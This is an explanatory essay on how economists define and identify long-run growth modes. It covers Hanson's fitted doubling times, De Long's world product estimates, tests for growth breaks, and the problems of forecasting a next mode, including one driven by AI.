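# What Counts as a New Mode of Economic Growth

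## What a growth mode is, and why the term needs a criterion

In the study of very long-run economic history, a growth mode is a long period in which the whole economy grows at one typical rate through one underlying process. Total output seems to grow at a roughly steady rate for most of that history, and very rarely the rate changes by a large factor. Writers who use the term usually count three modes. The economy took about 230,000 years to double when people lived by foraging, about 900 years when they lived by farming, and about 15 years in the industrial period.

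This picture comes mostly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a few steady growth curves to estimates of human output over two million years. Ten years later he retold the result for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. It is much harder to say what a development would have to do to start a fourth mode than to state the three numbers.

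### Doubling times and what they measure

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If it starts at size Y₀ and grows at rate g, its size after t years is Y₀e^(gt), and it doubles every 0.69/g years. The doubling time does not depend on the quantity's size, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 100 to 200. A quantity that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.6 per cent a year. One that doubles every 900 years grows by about 0.08 per cent a year, and one that doubles every 230,000 years by about 0.0003 per cent. At that rate, a population of 4 million gains about twelve people a year.

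The foraging doubling time is an average between two distant endpoints. Hanson starts with about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and ends with about 4 million modern humans just before farming. That 400-fold rise is about 8.6 doublings, or one roughly every 230,000 years. Steady growth between the endpoints is mostly an assumption, since the genetic study Hanson relies on could not rule out exponential growth but did not find evidence that it occurred.

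These figures describe doublings of world product, the total output of the human economy. For recent times, economists measure it by adding up the market value of all goods and services. Nobody has prices for the Stone Age, so Hanson, building on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, measures world product by the number of people the economy could support at a subsistence income.

This works because of what economists call the Malthusian condition. Suppose farmers in a valley get a better plough. They grow more food, more of their children survive, and the larger population crowds the same land until income per person is back near subsistence. Because the gain ends up as extra people, population roughly measures what the economy can produce. It has stopped doing so in the last century or two, because wealth has grown faster than population. The modern doubling time of 15 years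 is also only a round number. World product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

Economists call ideas non-rival, which means that many people can use the same idea at once. Only one family at a time can work with a given plough, but every village that hears of its design can use that design. If an economy's workers, land and tools all double, output doubles too, because the added workers can use the existing ideas and nobody has to invent them again. If the stock of ideas also becomes twice as productive, output rises fourfold.

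A larger economy can find more ideas, which make it larger still. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes this as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. By this logic growth should keep speeding up, and some writers do read history as one continuous acceleration, without separate modes. Roodman says that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Anyone who believes in modes therefore has to explain both the rare jumps and the long steady stretches between them.

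### Innovations inside an era and innovations that start one

The idea of modes depends on a distinction Hanson draws in the IEEE Spectrum article. He says most innovations, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, happen within an era and don't change its basic growth rate. A few "exceedingly rare" innovations do change the rate, and he says one led to agriculture and another to industry.

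Hanson puts writing and plastics in the same category and holds that the computer changed nothing fundamental. His main reason is diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them makes the tractor only slightly better, and the next improvement to the same part helps less. The world economy has more interacting parts than any machine, so a single invention should have even less effect on the whole.

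His earlier paper adds a second reason. Many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all of them have to slow down as they approach its size. If an economy doubles every 15 years, and an industry that starts at 1 per cent of it doubles every two, the industry would be as large as the whole economy after about 15 years. On Hanson's account, a change of mode is the exceptional case in which the fast process does not slow down and the economy speeds up to match it.

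The modern record fits this fairly well. Hanson points to a series for world output from 1950 to 2003 in which growth is relatively steady and no particular technology has a visible effect. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) covers a longer period for the United States, where income per person, rather than total output, grew roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's essay, raises the possibility that the country needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. If so, an innovation can help sustain the growth rate without raising it.

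Economists distinguish a level effect, which is a one-off rise in output, from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If an economy that doubles every 15 years became 20 per cent larger overnight and then went on doubling every 15 years, it would reach each later size about four years early. In the farming era, the same 20 per cent gain equalled some 240 years of ordinary growth. There are only a few data points per millennium for that era, so a one-off gain of that kind is easy to mistake for a faster growth rate.

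Older records also need care because flat output per person can hide growth in total output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the background paper to that year's economics prize, plots output per person in England from 1300 to 1680 and finds no persistent growth, despite the printing press, the compound microscope and much better navigation. This is good evidence that such inventions did not make people steadily richer, but weaker evidence that they did not raise total output, since under the Malthusian condition the gains would have gone into supporting a larger population.

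### Lists that disagree

The lack of a stated rule matters because people sort innovations differently. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) divides the growth of knowledge into eras and puts the first boundary in the 1960s or 1970s, when computers came into wide use, so farming and steam power fall in the same era. This is nearly the reverse of Hanson's list, in which industry starts a new era and the computer does not, even though the paper bases its dating on a curve of world population, which is much the same kind of series as Hanson's.

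Other counts differ. An IMF article (2025) ties industrial revolutions to general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, that are used across the whole economy, and suggests that we may be in the fourth. Roodman's survey of earlier work describes François Meyer's 1947 scheme, which has upswings at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Many scholars have also proposed a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson rejects that one in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, citing archaeological finds that point to a gradual change. But he is willing to add, speculatively, an era in which animal brains grew and perhaps an even earlier one for the universe.

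The economist Simon Kuznets raised the problem of missing rules after Walt Rostow divided economic development into stages. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) regretted that Rostow had not specified which characteristics distinguish modern growth from other types. In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets (1971) conceded that telling economic epochs apart is "a complicated intellectual choice" and asked whether the expansion into space continued an old trend or began a new epoch.

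### Circular explanations and forecasts by analogy

The most obvious rule is to divide the growth curve wherever it steepens and call each stretch a mode. This is harmless as a way of labelling history, but it becomes circular when somebody uses the label to explain the growth rate. If the industrial mode is defined as the period in which output doubles every 15 years or so, then being in the industrial mode can't explain why output now doubles that fast.

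Kuznets came near this in the same lecture. He proposed to identify each epoch by an "epochal innovation", a breakthrough in knowledge that dominates growth over a long period and spreads to much of the world. He then reasoned that modern growth rates were so much higher than earlier ones that some new epochal innovation must have produced them. This is a sound reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. Kuznets still had to name one, and he named modern science as the basis of technology, which historians can examine without looking at growth rates.

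Hanson has a similar candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. If the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, then part of the economy was growing at the new speed long before the whole economy did. Hanson says the coincidence supports this only weakly, but it is evidence independent of the growth curve, which an explanation needs to avoid circularity.

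The criterion matters even more for forecasting. Hanson's two transitions sped growth up about 250-fold and about 60-fold. If the next one falls in the same range, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is shorter than his own ratios allow.) This forecast rests on two cases and on the decision to class the next event with them. Someone who instead classes that event with electrification and the internet, which did not change the growth rate, will forecast that the doubling time stays at 15 years. Cold Takes accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but notes that there are no very strong reasons to expect modes to follow any pattern.

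Hanson argued about this in November 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended putting the arrival of humans, farming and industry in one class by appealing to the purpose of the class. Whether something resembles a hammer, he argued, depends on what one wants to know. Texture and colour matter for judging it as wall decoration, but not for working out how hard it is to carry around. He claimed that for questions about growth, the relevant features come from the economics of growth and innovation, and that the three arrivals are alike in those features.

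*Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) replied the next day that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving machines "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Yudkowsky asked where this grouping came from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from knowing what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second kind of prediction still holds in new cases. Hanson responded that Yudkowsky's own scenario also featured a sudden speed-up, due to an expanded feedback channel. That is a fair point, though attributing the speed-up to a feedback channel is already a claim about causes.

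Philosophers of science have not found a general rule that would settle such disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses an example to show why counting similarities fails. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Mary Hesse required a causal link between the features two cases share and the feature being inferred. According to the entry, this is too strict, because Benjamin Franklin rightly expected pointed rods to attract lightning from a list of properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, without knowing the cause. A class built on resemblance alone can therefore yield a good forecast, although Franklin had twelve points of agreement and could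 test his by experiment.

### The candidate criteria

The proposals for a rule divide along the line that Yudkowsky drew. A descriptive criterion looks only at what the growth curve does, and anyone with a good enough series of numbers can apply it. There is one main candidate of this kind:

- A new mode begins when the economy's doubling time falls by a large factor and then settles near the new value.

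A mechanistic criterion looks at what produces the curve. To apply it one has to know how the economy of the time worked, but one could in principle do so before any change in the growth rate became visible. Three candidates are of this kind:

- A new mode begins when output starts to increase an input, or the stock of ideas, that it could not increase before, so that growth feeds on itself in a new way.
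- A new mode begins when people start to make innovations, or to spread them to new users, by a much faster process than the old one.
- A new mode begins when information starts to pass between individuals or generations by a new route.

A descriptive criterion and a mechanistic one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Writing was plainly a new route for information, but Hanson lists it among the innovations that did not change the growth rate.

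## A step change in the doubling time

The descriptive criterion is purely statistical. Applying it requires fitting a curve to the record of world product and deciding how large a fall in the doubling time counts as a new mode. Hanson's paper on growth modes fits such a curve, and Roodman calls the paper sui generis in the small literature on very long-run growth.

### A sum of exponentials

In the May 2000 version, Hanson works from 54 estimates of world product, starting at two million BCE. Only two are older than 10,000 BCE, and they are based on populations of about 10,000 at the start and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The roughly 4 million foragers alive just before farming provide a third point for the foraging era. The three points fit steady growth fairly well, since population doubles about every 220,000 years between the first two and about every 250,000 years between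 the last two. But the middle estimate covers 1 million to 500,000 BCE, and Hanson simply put it at the midpoint.

His first model adds several exponential terms together:

W(t) = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t) + …

Here W is world product, and each term has its own size c and growth rate g. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and still eventually overtake the others. Hanson treats each term as a mode that begins to dominate when the term becomes the largest. He picks the sizes and rates that minimise the squared gaps between the logarithm of the curve and the logarithm of the data. With logarithms, a 10 per cent error counts equally for a population of 10,000 and for one of 6 billion. He settles on four terms.

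| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 270-fold | 7.5 |
| "??" | 58 years | 1730 | about 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4-fold | over 6.3 |

The curve with four exponential terms has an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy, has an average error of 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favours the exponential curve, which has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three. The error also measures only how closely a curve follows the estimates, so if the estimate for 750,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of three, a curve that passes through it is wrong by the same factor at that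 date.

The third row, which Hanson himself labels with question marks, is the main problem. He says this mode "seems more difficult to interpret" than the others, and suspects that it is there only because the industrial transition was slower than a plain sum allows. The arithmetic supports this. A term that doubles every 15 years takes just under a century to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the total when it overtakes one that doubles every 860. World growth took longer to speed up, so the fit uses an extra term to stretch the change out. Hanson reports that the fit is visibly much worse with only three terms.

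The statistical definition doesn't rule out the extra mode. The doubling time fell about fifteenfold around 1730, and the new rate dominated for some 170 years. Excluding it requires a reason other than the growth curve, such as the lack of any way of life or technology that began in 1730 and gave way to another in 1903.

### A formula with one mode fewer

Hanson's second model lets each transition be as sudden or as gradual as the data suggest. He replaces the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input to production can replace another:

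C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old mode's contribution is x, the new mode's is y, and the power a sets how sharp the change is. When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When a is very large, the formula gives the larger of x and y, so the economy switches instantly to the faster mode. As a approaches zero, the transition becomes extremely slow.

The growth rate shows how this works. If x grows at rate p and y at the faster rate q, the whole economy grows at

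g = (1 − w)p + wq, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

The weight w rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/(a(q − p)) years, so halving a doubles the length of the transition. Hanson interprets a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, as farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two modes help each other grow.

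To combine three modes, he puts one CES formula inside another, which again takes eight adjustable numbers.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

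The model with three CES modes has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the four exponentials, and it no longer includes the 58-year mode. Hanson prefers this model, but the data barely favour it. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of the paper, he still offers both descriptions and says that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

The three-mode version also, awkwardly, has industry becoming the larger part of the economy only in 2020. With a power of 0.094, the move from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s. The present doubling time of about 15 years is then a stage on the way to 6.3 years, a speed the world economy has never reached. Hanson concedes that much of today's non-farm economy must then belong to the "old" mode. Hal Finney read an earlier draft on a mailing list. In *Re: Singulatarian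 in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether the world's farms could really still be producing more than its industry, and doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years.

Finney's message also preserves the tables from that draft, which used older estimates of prehistoric population. With those estimates, the plain sum needed five terms and the CES version four. In the CES version, growth among foragers sped up about tenfold around 691,000 BCE, as the doubling time fell from 1,367,000 years to 130,000. Three weeks later, in a message under the same title, Hanson (2000) announced that he had switched to more recent population estimates, and the CES version now had three modes. Removing three old figures and adding two new ones was enough to eliminate the prehistoric speed-up.

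Roodman has a different objection to the sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and only took longer to become visible, which is hard to believe. The fitted farming term, followed backwards from 4700 BCE, shrinks to less than one person by about 24,000 BCE. One possible reply is Hanson's suggestion that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In that case the formula is only a convenient description of the curve, and the explanation has to come from whatever sets the threshold.

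### Forecasts from 1900 and from 2000

A curve with eight adjustable numbers should fit the past, so forecasts are a better test. Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the growth of world product over the next century. The plain sum gave a factor of 35 and the CES version a factor of 22, compared with an actual factor of 37.

Hanson's preferred model thus did worse, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 rather than 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3), and Hanson concludes that the models predict growth rates better than dates. The plain sum's result is impressive, but Hanson chose four terms after seeing the whole series, and a forecaster in 1900 would not have known to use four.

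The CES version's fitted numbers imply that growth should have kept speeding up after 2000 and that world product should have doubled in about 13 years. The plain sum implies a little over 15. Roodman's figures show that the doubling took 19 years. However, Hanson's series includes a fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, which adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to annual growth. Adding the same allowance to the recent figures shortens the doubling time to about 16 years, which is close to the plain sum's forecast but still too slow for the CES version. The plain sum, which includes a mode that nobody can identify, has now forecast better than the CES version twice.

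### When the foraging era began

The size of the first step, from foraging to farming, depends heavily on when the foraging economy began. The foragers' doubling time of 230,000 years comes from spreading 8.6 doublings over 2 million years. If the relevant economy began only 200,000 years ago, with the same starting population of 10,000, the doubling time was about 23,000 years. Farming, with a doubling time of about 900 years, then sped up growth 25-fold instead of 250-fold.

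Using the shorter span means discarding the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. But that is one rough figure for a very long period, and one could reasonably argue that those populations were not part of the economy that later adopted farming.

The abruptness of the first step is also uncertain. With the CES power of 2.4, the change from foraging growth to farming growth takes about 2,400 years. But in a later Overcoming Bias post testing his model against archaeology, Hanson says it predicts a much more gradual change, a smooth acceleration from around 100,000 years ago to about 5,000 years ago. If foragers doubled every 230,000 years, that acceleration took less than half of one foraging doubling time and still looks like a step. If they doubled every 23,000 years, it lasted about four doubling times, which is too gradual to call a step.

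### How big a step has to be

With the observed 15-year doubling time for industry, the smaller of Hanson's two speed-ups is about 60-fold. He doesn't propose 60-fold as the minimum for a new mode, and it would be a poor one. The four-term table splits the industrial revolution into two steps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, so a 60-fold minimum would leave farming as the only new mode in the last 10,000 years.

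A forecaster could set the threshold as low as a threefold rise in the growth rate. World growth of about 3 per cent a year would then have to pass 10 per cent and stay there. Better policies and a boom across most of the poorer countries might conceivably double world growth for a while, but they could hardly triple it for long. Both steps in the four-term table meet this threshold, including the one into the 58-year mode.

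Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, sets a higher bar. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world product could come to grow by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate. Growth of 30 per cent would double world product every 2.6 years. Davidson uses the figure to define explosive growth, not a growth mode. He lists the objection that such growth is very far outside anything yet observed, which would also have been true of 3 per cent growth in the farming era.

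The definition needs to limit how long the change may take, as well as set a minimum size. In the series Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. If a tenfold rise were enough, each of the later dates would mark a new mode, even if growth had risen gradually throughout. A sensible limit comes from Hanson's observation in IEEE Spectrum that each switch took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took a few millennia to set in, while the economy before it took a quarter of a million years to double. Industry took a few centuries, compared with a doubling time of 900 years for the farming economy.

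The new rate also has to last, and its duration is better measured in doublings than in years. Hanson points out that a mode with a doubling time of two years could run through twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, and be over in forty years. In the farming era, forty years was too short for anyone to notice growth. A one-off improvement that makes the economy four times larger produces two quick doublings and then stops, so two doublings are not enough to show that the growth rate has changed for good. Hanson names no minimum, but the fewest in his tables is 3.2, for the mode with a 58-year doubling time.

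### Tests for breaks, and why national booms don't count

To test for a change in a growth rate, statisticians typically fit one straight line to the logarithm of output, then two lines that meet at a candidate date, and measure how much the second line improves the fit. They repeat this for every possible date and keep the one that improves the fit most. Because a search over many dates will find some improvement by chance, the best break must improve the fit more than a break at a date chosen in advance would have to in order to count as statistically significant. Later versions of the test allow for several breaks in the same series.

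These tests need many observations on both sides of the break. Economists have them for most countries since about 1950, but the world's foraging era has only three data points, too few for any test to find much. The tests also assume a shape for growth between breaks. If output rises by a fixed amount each year, its percentage growth rate keeps falling, and a test that assumes constant percentage growth will report one slowdown after another.

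A break can also be statistically significant without being large. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, reject significance as a criterion for this reason. They point out that if two countries speed up by the same amount, a test might detect only the one whose output normally fluctuates less. They use a break regression to choose the year an episode starts, but they select the episodes with fixed thresholds. Income per person has to grow by at least 3.5 per cent a year for eight years and at least 2 percentage points faster than before, and output has to end above its earlier peak, which excludes recoveries.

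This filter finds 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992. The thresholds are "admittedly arbitrary", and the count depends on them. A five-year window gives 125 episodes and a ten-year window gives 37. Several of the 83 look very large by the standards of growth modes. South Korea's growth rate rose from 0.6 to 6.9 per cent a year in 1962, more than elevenfold, and China's rose from 1.7 to 6.7 per cent in 1978. The ratio is meaningless for Nigeria in 1967, because income per person had been shrinking.

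None of these booms started a new growth mode. A country well behind the richest ones can grow very fast by adopting techniques that others already use, but it slows down as the gap closes, as Roodman notes happened in Japan. Many booms end before the gap closes. Of the 69 that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for another decade, 37 kept up growth of at least 2 per cent a year and 16 turned into decline. World output grew fairly steadily through the same decades, so dozens of national accelerations had little visible effect on global growth.

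The shape of a country's growth curve can't show whether the country is catching up with others or starting a new mode of growth. Britain's industrial growth also began as a national acceleration. To distinguish Britain in 1800 from South Korea in 1962, one has to know something about the cause of growth, namely that the Koreans could import techniques already in use abroad. The alternative is to wait until growth in world product speeds up, which took generations for industry.

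Fixed thresholds also miss changes that are large but slow. *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, points out that the Hausmann filter finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite the country's impressive growth. Indian growth never rose by 2 percentage points and held the gain for eight years during that period. The same filter, designed to catch cases like South Korea, would also miss the industrial revolution, the largest acceleration in recorded history. On Hanson's CES curve, the growth rate of world product never rises by more than about 0.2 percentage points in eight years.

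Even in a well-documented country, the estimated size of a break in growth depends on assumptions about production. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. They find no growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Their model lets land become less important as steam power spreads. When they hold the importance of land fixed and use the same data, the break in 1810 becomes much larger, because the productivity estimate then includes growth that came from the economy's declining dependence on land.

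### Counting doublings

Hanson also uses the fitted modes to forecast when the next one will arrive and how fast it will be. He assumes that the speed-up at each transition and the number of doublings in each mode come from distributions that stay the same over time. In the CES version, the earlier speed-ups then imply a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

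The precision is mostly an artifact of the model. For one of the three speed-ups, Hanson compares the growth of human population with the growth of animal brains, which he includes as a reference mode with a doubling time of 34 million years. Another relies on the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. When he applies the same method to the four-term sum, he gets a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. In the December 2000 abstract, he gives a doubling time in days but writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" it.

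The dates vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the four-term sum puts its end at 1963, 2032 or 2066, or at 2162 if the earlier mode is brain growth. The CES version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Hanson later counted, in IEEE Spectrum, nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and inferred that the next transition already seems overdue.

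"Overdue" assumes that modes have a normal lifespan, and two finished modes are too few to establish one. Suppose instead that a mode is equally likely to end in any doubling, however long it has already lasted. A forecaster who starts with no firm view about the average length can then learn from the 8.9 and 7.6 doublings of the finished modes in the CES table and the ten so far of the current one, which add up to 26.5. The chance that the industrial mode lasts at least x more doublings is

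(26.5 / (26.5 + x))²

where the exponent is the number of finished modes. This gives a chance of about 14 per cent that the mode ends within the next two doublings. The odds of its having ended reach one half only after 11 more, which would take about two centuries at 19 years each. To raise the 14 per cent to even odds, the forecaster would need other evidence that is about six times as likely if a transition is near as if it isn't.

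The estimate of two centuries is no more reliable than "overdue", because it depends just as much on the assumed distribution. With a Pareto distribution, which allows for the occasional extremely long mode, the same three numbers give a halfway point of roughly 175 more doublings. World product would by then have grown by a factor of more than 10⁵², which is surely impossible, so the forecaster would have to rely heavily on physical limits to bound the forecast, because the historical data can't.

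## Which quantity has to speed up

All the doubling times so far describe world product. Measuring population or the typical person's standard of living instead gives a different list of modes from the same history. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998), the source of most of Hanson's data, lists population, income per person and world product for dates from one million BCE to 2000.

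### Three series, three lists of modes

The doubling times below follow from De Long's figures, without his allowance for new goods. Hanson replaced De Long's older estimates of foraging populations, so the first row differs a little from Hanson's 230,000 years.

| Period | Population | Income per person | World product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BCE | 200,000 years | rose 1 per cent in all | 200,000 years |
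| 5000 BCE–1500 CE | 1,000 years | rose 34 per cent in all | 950 years |
| 1500–1800 | 280 years | 600 years | 190 years |
| 1900–2000 | 51 years | 44 years | 24 years |

The growth rate of world product rose about 200-fold with farming and about 40-fold with industry, which gives the usual three modes. Population growth also rose about 200-fold with farming, but only about 20-fold with industry, and the second increase has not lasted. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, which lengthens the doubling time from 33 years to 66. Measured by population, then, the industrial mode has been slowing since 1968. Growth in world product has also slowed since then, but by less.

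Income per person gives a third list, which leaves out farming. Income per person rose by a third over 6,500 years of farming, far less than its fivefold rise in the twentieth century, and even that small rise is doubtful. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of the paper with additions, De Long cites evidence from skeletons that men in farming societies averaged about 63 inches (160 cm) tall. Men before farming averaged about 69 inches (175 cm), as they do today. This suggests that farming made the typical person poorer, if height is a fair guide to diet.

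These measures belong to one family. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, De Long proposes an index of the technology in use, which multiplies income per person by the square root of population. More generally, one can define

A = yN^b

where y is income per person, N is population and b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0 this is income per person, and with b = 1 it is world product. De Long picks ½ as a compromise, because extra people use up scarce resources but also bring hands and brains, and he does not insist on it. The growth rate of A is the growth rate of y plus b times the growth rate of N.

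The choice of b matters much more for the step from farming to industry than for the step from foraging to farming. While income stays flat, a smaller b slows foraging and farming growth in the same proportion, so the step between them stays the same size. The step to industry gets larger as b shrinks, because most of the earlier growth was in population and much of the industrial growth is in income. With the figures in the table, that step is about 40-fold for b = 1, nearly 60-fold for b = ½ and about 350-fold for b = 0.

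De Long's own figures for the index also divide history into more periods, and the start of farming barely stands out. The index grew 0.002 per cent a year in the last 40,000 years of foraging and 0.005 per cent in the first 5,000 years of farming. Both rates are lower than the 0.009 per cent he gives for 73,000 to 48,000 BCE, when humans were recovering from a population bottleneck. Growth rose to 0.03 per cent in the Bronze Age, 0.33 per cent between 1770 and 1870, and at least 2.1 per cent after that. De Long puts the great watershed at 1870, a century after the usual date for the industrial revolution.

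### How much the early figures can show

De Long estimated world product before 1820 by inferring income per person from population growth and multiplying it by population. He based the inference on Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which went back to 1820. Between then and the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held before 1820.

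De Long's figures for world product before 1820 are therefore population figures with a small adjustment, which is also derived from population. For example, the population estimate is 360 million for both 1200 and 1300, and the series shows income per person falling from $386 to $331 over that century because population growth had stopped. In the 2014 reprint, De Long admits that "we can make data up out of thin air" this way. The method can also get the direction of change wrong. Because farmers multiplied faster than foragers, it makes the people of 1000 BCE 37 per cent richer than those of 10,000 BCE, although skeletal evidence suggests they were poorer.

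Before the nineteenth century, any curve fitted to this series is therefore fitted to population estimates, which are also weak. De Long remarks that the compilers mostly agree, which does not mean they are right, "just that they are the same". *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) explains some of the agreement. The most popular source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which also supplies Hanson's figures from 10,000 BCE onwards. Its figures before 1500 are mostly guesses. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for the year 1 partly because it fitted an exponential curve better, and where they had no records they tended to infer population from the kind of economy they thought a place had.

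Both habits make modes harder to identify. If the compilers assumed exponential growth, the steady growth of the farming era is partly their assumption and can't count fully as evidence for a mode. If they gave a region more people because they believed it was farming, its population can't be independent evidence of what farming did. Maddison's series offers little help as a check because it relies heavily on the same atlas before 1500. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only one other serious attempt to measure world growth over the long run, De Long's.

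The date of the farming transition is especially sensitive to the population estimates. Hanson's fits put it shortly after 5000 BCE because the population series rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, then reaches 14 million by 3000 BCE. One compiler, Blaxter, puts the population around 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others do. With 40 million people at that date, population would have doubled every 1,500 years before 5000 BCE and only every 2,400 years in the five millennia after it, so the speed-up would have come thousands of years earlier. Archaeologists can date the first farms without population estimates, but they can't tell from the farms alone when the world economy began to grow faster.

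The size of the step is more certain than its date. The population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, which is 5.4 doublings, or one every 1,850 years. If the total rise is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the average doubling time is still between about 1,600 and 2,300 years. That is far shorter than the foraging economy's doubling time, whether that was 200,000 years or the 23,000 years implied if foraging began only 200,000 years ago.

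### Brains, the universe and a change of subject

Hanson extends the sequence to times before there were any people to count. He takes two trends from the fossil record over the last 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume, relative to body volume raised to the power ⅔, doubled about every 50 million. Together they give the growth of the largest brains:

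1/50 + (⅔ × 1/70) ≈ 1/34

The size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, some 16 times in all. When Hanson adds this as a mode before foraging, foraging looks like a speed-up of about 150-fold, close to the later ones. He warns that brain growth and economic growth are not directly comparable, since a bigger brain does not obviously mean a bigger world product. His still earlier mode, the growth of the universe, has too few doublings to establish a steady rate, since he says it has "barely completed one doubling time", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The history of life, on a postcard?* (2004).

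The 150-fold figure also has a mathematical problem, because it depends on whether one measures brains by volume or by diameter. Volume rises with the cube of diameter, so a brain that doubles in volume every 34 million years doubles in diameter only every 102 million. Measuring the same fossils by diameter would therefore give a speed-up of about 450-fold. The comparison between foraging and farming avoids this problem if one counts people in both periods. Using the square root of population for both would make both doubling times twice as long and leave their ratio unchanged.

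Hanson links the periods by suggesting that one mode has to reach a certain scale before the next can begin. On this view, human culture could not begin until animal brains were large enough. But this causal claim doesn't make the ratio between a brain's doubling time and a population's any less arbitrary.

Yudkowsky objects to using the size of the economy as the measure, even for farming. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he concedes that farming was a watershed but doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful, cumulative thinking, especially before writing. He thinks farming mattered because settled life led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. If the measure were accumulated thought, the largest speedup might therefore come with writing, which Hanson treats as an innovation within the farming era.

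### A new measure for each era

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, accepts that the measure has to change. In *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* (2018), he argues that each era opens a previously inactive dimension of development and redefines what the economy produces and what it needs to produce it. In *Accelerating Growth in the Past* (2022), he lists the dimensions as habitat capacity, ecosystem information, population, scientific knowledge, GDP and useful data. The cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital revolutions separate them.

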